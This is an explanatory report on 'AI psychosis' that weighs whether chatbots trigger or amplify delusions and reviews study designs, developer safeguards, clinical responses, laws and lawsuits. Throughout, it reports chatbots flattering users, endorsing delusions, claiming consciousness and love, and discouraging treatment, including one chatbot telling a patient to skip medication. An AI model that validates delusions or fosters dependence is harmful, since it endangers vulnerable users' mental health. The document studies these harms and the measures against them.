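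Some psychiatrists think a chatbot could trigger a psychotic episode. Stephan Taylor of the University of Michigan knows from experience that people with an underlying vulnerability can develop psychosis after an upsetting or powerful event, such as a breakup, a death or first use of a strong drug. *AI and psychosis*, from the university's medical school, suggests that a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger. Taylor had heard of such cases but had not treated one.

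Sakata thinks chatbots speed up an illness and make it more severe, but he doesn't think they are the cause. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities," he says. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps her up every night. She sees fewer people and gets worse.

The most sceptical view is that the chatbot supplies only new content for an illness that would have developed anyway. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use offer some support for this view. Their cases suggest that AI can become part of a delusion without a conversation, as radio and the internet did before it, though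 some of these patients may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

The dispute over whether chatbots trigger episodes or amplify them is partly about words. Sakata likens chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. Doctors still say that smoking causes lung cancer. If chatbots bring on episodes that some vulnerable people would not otherwise have had, they cause those episodes in the same sense, even though every patient also had another risk factor.

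Calling the chatbot an amplifier is also a claim about cause, though it sounds more cautious. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that current evidence can't establish that chatbots worsen psychosis, let alone start it. Vanderbilt's 64% figure doesn't settle this, because the raters put patients in the AI psychosis group only if chatbot use seemed to have worsened their symptoms, so the group was bound to contain many amplifier cases. According to Lee, Sheffield also said that the study can't show whether AI causes or worsens psychosis.

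The influence may also run both ways. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that unrecognised symptoms may lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, which may then make the symptoms worse. A man who can't sleep because he feels watched might open ChatGPT at two in the morning and still be awake at five because of its replies.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about the population and about individual patients:

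| The chatbot as | First episodes in the population | Course of the illness | After the person stops using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rise as chatbot use spreads | Some patients would otherwise have stayed well | The delusion may fade, unless the illness now sustains itself |
| Amplifier | Change little | Longer or more severe episodes, and more relapses | The patient improves but still has the underlying illness |
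| New content | Do not change | Much like that of similar patients who don't use chatbots | The illness continues, perhaps with a different theme |

A trigger could also bring forward an illness that would have started a few years later. In that case, the number of first episodes would rise for a while and patients would be younger when they fell ill, but the share of people who ever become psychotic would stay the same.

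So far there is little sign of a large rise in cases. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous says that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. He concludes that chatbots are very rarely the catalyst. Lee reports that Iris Sommer, a researcher not involved in the Vanderbilt study, was also surprised by how few AI-linked cases it found. Yet the Vanderbilt team began its search because its clinicians were seeing more AI-related delusions. Both impressions could be right if AI is appearing in more delusions without adding many new patients.

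Population rates can rule out a common trigger more easily than a rare one. If a region normally records 400 first episodes of psychosis a year, chance alone would usually move the count between about 360 and 440. Ten extra cases caused by chatbots would be undetectable in the yearly totals. Vanderbilt's raters identified only three catalyst cases in more than three years.

There is also little evidence about what happens after people stop using a chatbot. In Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, Taylor says that in some cases he has heard about, delusions faded after someone took the person away from the chatbot or told them to ask a different one. This would make sense if the chatbot was helping to maintain the delusion, but people who leave a chatbot often start sleeping again, return to their families or receive treatment at about the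 same time. Jaswant Singh Chail's belief in his chatbot, however, outlasted his access to it, and Ms A relapsed when her chatbot was giving her little encouragement.

Chatbots probably do worsen some existing or emerging illnesses. The transcripts show them endorsing delusions and discouraging treatment, and it would be surprising if this never had an effect. The case that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker. Sarma considers it unlikely in anyone without risk factors, though he says nobody knows for sure. People with a hidden vulnerability look no different from anyone else until they become ill.

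### Should it have its own diagnosis?

Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against a separate diagnosis. A recognised name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as adding gaming disorder to ICD-11 drew attention to problem gaming. It could also lead to specific treatments, give researchers a common definition, and make patients' experiences more credible to doctors and insurers. The unusual mix of symptoms in the reported cases is another argument in favour.

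However, existing diagnoses already fit most of these patients. ICD-11 includes acute and transient psychotic disorder for short episodes that come on suddenly, and patients whose schizophrenia or bipolar disorder gets worse still have the same illness. Psychiatrists also routinely record stressful events that may have contributed to an episode, and they could record chatbot use the same way. Au Yeung and colleagues add that a diagnosis can change the people who receive it. Someone who has read about AI psychosis, or discussed it with a chatbot, may begin to interpret their own experiences in its terms.

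A diagnosis modelled on substance-induced psychosis would need good evidence that the chatbot brought on the illness, and that evidence doesn't exist yet. Most of the benefits of a new diagnosis don't require one, since doctors can ask about chatbots and researchers can agree on a working definition without it. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to write that definition together. Instead of asking whether a patient has AI psychosis, Torous would ask the narrower question of whether AI was the catalyst.

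### Studies that could settle the question

The most direct way to find out whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first is to compare chat logs with medical records. Sarma's group, in collaboration with Stanford, is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their logs (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). The timestamped messages could show whether a patient voiced a delusion before the chatbot encouraged it, and whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. But patients who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse, and the logs omit any symptoms that patients never mentioned to the chatbot.

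Researchers could also ask every patient with a first episode about their earlier chatbot use and put the same questions to healthy people of the same age. This would be fairly quick, but patients who had begun to blame the chatbot might remember their use differently. A cohort study would avoid that problem by recording chatbot use, sleep, drug use and isolation first, then following people to see who becomes ill. Shah and Morrin call for long-term studies of whole populations, which would have to be enormous. At Vanderbilt's rate, 10,000 mental health patients would produce about one case in three years, so a smaller study would need to recruit people already at high risk of psychosis.

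None of these designs would fully separate the chatbot's effect from the reasons people turn to it. Random assignment would, but researchers can't ethically give people a flattering chatbot to see whether it makes them psychotic. They could instead take a group of high-risk patients and offer a random half of them help cutting down their chatbot use. If those patients had fewer or milder episodes than the rest, it would show that chatbots do more than give delusions new content.

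Changes to the products offer another way to test whether chatbots are the cause, provided that hospitals routinely record which chatbots their patients use. If sycophancy contributes to these cases, replacing a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one should reduce cases among that company's users but not among users of other chatbots. If cases fell in both groups, the cause would more likely be something else, such as doctors losing interest in asking about chatbots.

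## What can interrupt the process

Developers, doctors and lawmakers can try to make chatbots safer for people who are losing touch with reality without first proving that chatbots cause psychosis, and they have already tried several measures. Most of the evidence on these measures is about what chatbots write or what people say they would do, with very little on whether anyone stayed well.

### Questioning a belief kindly

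Clinicians who treat psychosis try to take a patient's fear seriously without agreeing with the delusion behind it. Aquilina and colleagues call this "non-collusive empathy". They cite research in which psychiatrists in acute care asked what patients believed and how it affected them. The psychiatrists were cautious about questioning whether the beliefs were true, because a patient who feels attacked may stop cooperating. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* similarly describes treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation.

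*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update in which OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do something similar. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. In one sample conversation, a terrified user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." This is blunter than the psychiatrists' cautious questioning. The reply also offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, then ends by inviting the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

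OpenAI estimated that the update reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% in difficult real conversations about mental health, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations, the share of replies that an automated grader rated acceptable rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were undesirable. None of these figures measures whether users became less deluded.

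Developers can also add instructions to an existing model, but the obvious instruction may not work. Aquilina and colleagues had models assess the user's distress before each reply. This made the models safer with users who were only distressed, but not with users who were also deluded, and it did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions. The models confirmed significantly fewer delusions when they instead assessed whether the user was deluded and then drafted advice to themselves on how to respond. Even then, they suggested help to deluded users less often than to users without delusions. The models most prone to confirming delusions were also unreliable at recognising them.

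A reply can challenge a belief and still seem to support it. One person who graded conversations for Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short statement that appeared to validate them. Someone hoping for agreement might remember only that statement.

### Avoiding claims of love and consciousness

Developers could also train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or in love. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, GPT-4o at one point claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while one grader praised the newer GPT-5 for avoiding such claims and calming the user's more delusional impulses.

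No experiment seems to have removed only these claims and measured users' beliefs. The closest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, in which colder chatbots left people less attached and less inclined to think AI was conscious, but were also less engaging.

Deciding what counts as a claim is also hard. In another of OpenAI's sample replies, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, which is a sensible thing to tell a lonely person. But it also says it is "really glad" the user enjoys their conversations and that it can be there at any time. Even a plain denial may not be enough, as Jaswant Singh Chail's case showed.

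### Facts and conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a false belief comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. A study of more than 2,100 people found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average (Axios, *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024). In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested why this works.

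Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model summarised the theory in a sentence, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it, and rated it again. In the first experiment, 1,290 people were randomly assigned to different versions of the procedure, including these:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
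|---|---|
| Standard: the chatbot argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| The chatbot is told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot must persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard one, though the experiment was too small to detect modest differences. In a second experiment with 903 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. After the standard conversation, 23% of those who had thought their theory was probably true now thought it was probably false.

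The chatbot's identity and warmth seem to matter less than the evidence it presents. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which conspiracy beliefs fell about as much whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, said in an interview published by To Vima that in newer experiments affirming and neutral chatbots worked equally well, while a condescending one was somewhat less effective if people knew it was an AI.

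Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method with people who have delusions, and there are good reasons to expect weaker results. A delusion by definition resists contrary evidence. The method also depends on facts, which a chatbot can supply about the moon landing but not about why a neighbour moved his bins. It might do better with a supposed mathematical breakthrough, which it can check, or with a belief that chatbots are conscious, where it can at least explain how they work. The researchers also instructed their chatbot to disagree from the start, whereas a chatbot that has spent two weeks helping to build a delusion would have to contradict its own earlier replies.

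### Breaks, new conversations and safer models

ChatGPT now shows what OpenAI calls "gentle reminders" to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI has not reported whether the reminders shorten sessions or help people who are becoming deluded, and Platformer notes that users can easily ignore them. A firm limit on session length would be harder to ignore and might protect sleep, which many of the patients in the case reports had lost. But it could cut someone off during a crisis at night, when they may have no one else to talk to.

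A break may also achieve little if the user returns to the same conversation. The chatbot's earlier replies would still be there, and Mehta and colleagues found that these had the strongest influence on its later delusional replies. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off would remove the earlier replies, but the user would still have the belief and could explain it again.

OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. It has not published the effect of this separately from that of its other changes. Newer models endorse delusions much less often in tests, so switching should improve many replies if the software detects the problem in time. But the user may also notice the switch. Someone in love with a chatbot could feel that a stranger has interrupted, and look for a product that lets them keep the old model.

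In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Its ordinary memory might store that a widow's dead husband sends her signs, while a safety summary could record that she had talked about joining him. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others, but OpenAI did not give the underlying rates. The summaries don't cover delusions unless there is also a risk of such harm, and they require the company to keep notes on people's worst moments.

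### Alerting someone the user trusts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a trusted contact. The nominee has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with encouragement to check in but no details of the chat.

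The feature can't help many people if few know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked several ChatGPT users about it, and none had seen it advertised. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption", without giving numbers, and that it was not yet available in voice mode.

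Trusted Contact responds to self-harm, so a man who writes only about his neighbour's coded messages would not trigger it. Extending it to delusions would produce many false alarms because delusions are rare. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, and software detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about 6 correctly and 100 wrongly. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but they would have to read many private conversations.

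### Warnings

A chatbot can also warn users about its limits before they start. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 768 college students in China. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot that offered general mental health information and reassurance. The description also included, at random, a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care, a promise to protect users' data, both, or neither.

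The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. "Overreliance" here means how likely they thought they were to trust the chatbot when they should see a professional.

| Message | Overreliance | Intention to seek professional help | Intention to use the chatbot within its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.10 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| Privacy promise | 3.03 | 3.39 | 3.66 |
| Warning | 2.66 | 3.77 | 3.48 |
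| Both | 2.42 | 3.96 | 4.00 |

The warning did not put students off using the chatbot, which is encouraging. But nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, and the questions closely followed the warning's advice. A student who has just read that people in severe distress should contact a professional will probably agree that they would do so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a warning would affect someone who has spent months talking to a chatbot they love. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even users who understood sycophancy sometimes spiralled into delusion.

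The promise of privacy made students more willing to use the chatbot, but it would mislead them if staff might read their messages or notify a relative. A truthful promise would have to include those exceptions, which might make it less reassuring.

Refoua and colleagues suggest questions users can ask themselves, such as whether a chat is replacing a conversation they should be having with a friend, or whether they feel anxious when they can't reach the chatbot. These questions may help someone notice dependence early, but they are less likely to help once the person believes that only the chatbot is telling the truth.

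### What doctors, relatives and fellow sufferers can do

Doctors can respond to a patient's chatbot use only if they know about it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas recommend asking young people with psychosis how many hours a day they spend with chatbots, whether they keep the conversations secret, and whether they rely on them for emotional support. In the case they describe, a peer-support worker learned how much the patient relied on Noah, the chatbot that told him to skip his medication.

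His doctors asked about the relationship and told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but they did not argue about whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with people and are not conscious clinicians. Together they also planned for him to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks, while an in-person social anxiety group became his main support.

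The patient improved, but he had also switched to injections of his medication, so the limits on chatbot use may have contributed little. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas based the plan on general principles for treating shared delusions and reducing harm online. It has not been tested on its own, and it depended on his willingness to cooperate. Confiscating his phone might have convinced him that Noah was the only one on his side.

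Refoua and colleagues see another reason for therapists to ask about chatbot use. What patients tell a chatbot, and what they hope to hear from it, can reveal needs they have not mentioned in therapy. For example, if a patient tells ChatGPT about her nightmares because it never looks worried, knowing this can help her therapist listen to her.

Some people stop believing the delusion after checking it with another source. Allan Brooks, who thought he had discovered a world-changing formula, told The New York Times in 2025 that he stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini and got the reply that it was very unlikely to be real. Gemini's context window contained none of his long history with ChatGPT. The psychiatrist Stephan Taylor had heard of similar cases. Asking another chatbot is risky, however, because it might also agree, and the user could take that as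 independent confirmation.

Relatives are often the first to notice a problem. Like Noah's doctors, they can ask what the chatbot has been saying and talk about lost sleep or missed work before arguing about the belief. Support groups such as the Human Line Project, which Brooks joined, can help with the shame afterwards, since other members have believed similar things. There seems to be no study of how well such groups work, and they probably reach mainly people who have already begun to doubt the chatbot.

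### Laws and lawsuits

Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. New York's requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's, SB 243, also requires such a procedure and, for children, a reminder every three hours to take a break. Neither law is mainly about delusions. Most people in the reported cases already knew they were talking to an AI, so reminding them may not change much.

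In December 2025, state attorneys general (42 of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*) wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Character.AI and Replika. giga.law's *State Attorneys General Warn Companies About 'Delusional' Chatbots* (2025) reports that the letter went to 13 companies and warned that their chatbots might be breaking state laws. The letter said that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or "assured users that they were not delusional", as quoted in Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire*.

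The attorneys general wanted companies to publish how quickly they detect and respond to such replies, and to notify users who had received them. Publishing these times would let outsiders compare companies. Notifying users is more delicate, because someone who believes a technology company is watching him might be alarmed by a message saying it has reviewed his conversations.

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. In March 2026, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that long use of ChatGPT had caused her severe psychiatric problems and delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company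 had concealed serious risks, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

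OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts, and with states on industry-wide policies. Most of the protections it listed are for teenagers, but many of the people in the reported delusion cases are adults.

Courts have not yet tested the states' claims. If the cases go to trial, they could reveal internal evidence about what OpenAI knew. The cases also give companies a reason to intervene early and often, which may not always be best for users.

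### Could safeguards drive people away?

Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them, worry about them or report them. If it starts to question their beliefs or may alert someone, they could hide their thoughts from it or switch to one with fewer safeguards, and those with the most to hide may switch first.

The case for intervening anyway is that the user may have told nobody but the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody knows whether an alert would have saved her, but the people who loved her never had the chance to respond. Therapists also break confidentiality in an emergency, and many people still confide in them.

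Some people at risk want this kind of help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But these members had already joined a group to talk about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubts that people who have never told anyone would sign up, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the participants at highest risk were the least keen on being referred elsewhere.

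There is little direct evidence on whether disagreement makes people stop using a chatbot. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting a conversation with a chatbot that argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 2.4% of those who chatted about something else. Most people tolerated the argument, but they were paid, and it lasted only one conversation. Velez and colleagues found that people were less inclined to keep using a chatbot that secretly argued against their political views.

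Ajmani and colleagues, who also interviewed 16 mental health experts, propose a middle course, which is to judge a chatbot by whether it leaves a person in crisis more prepared to take a helpful step and less likely to do something harmful. For many people that step would be contacting another person. Instead of only giving the widow a helpline number, a chatbot could help her write a text asking her sister to come over. The study's respondents rarely used helplines, so a smaller request to someone familiar may be more realistic.

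The risk of driving people away probably depends on the measure. Gently questioning a belief or suggesting a call to a friend leaves the user in control and seems worth doing early. Notifying someone else takes away some of that control, so it is easier to justify when the danger is immediate or the user has agreed beforehand. Someone with bipolar disorder might choose a contact while well and list the signs that should prompt a message. This would not help people who have never been ill before, and they made up most of the Vanderbilt patients whose symptoms chatbots seemed to worsen.

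Developers are in the best position to find out how users react. OpenAI has published how many replies improved, but not how many of the people who received them called someone, went to bed or opened a different chatbot.
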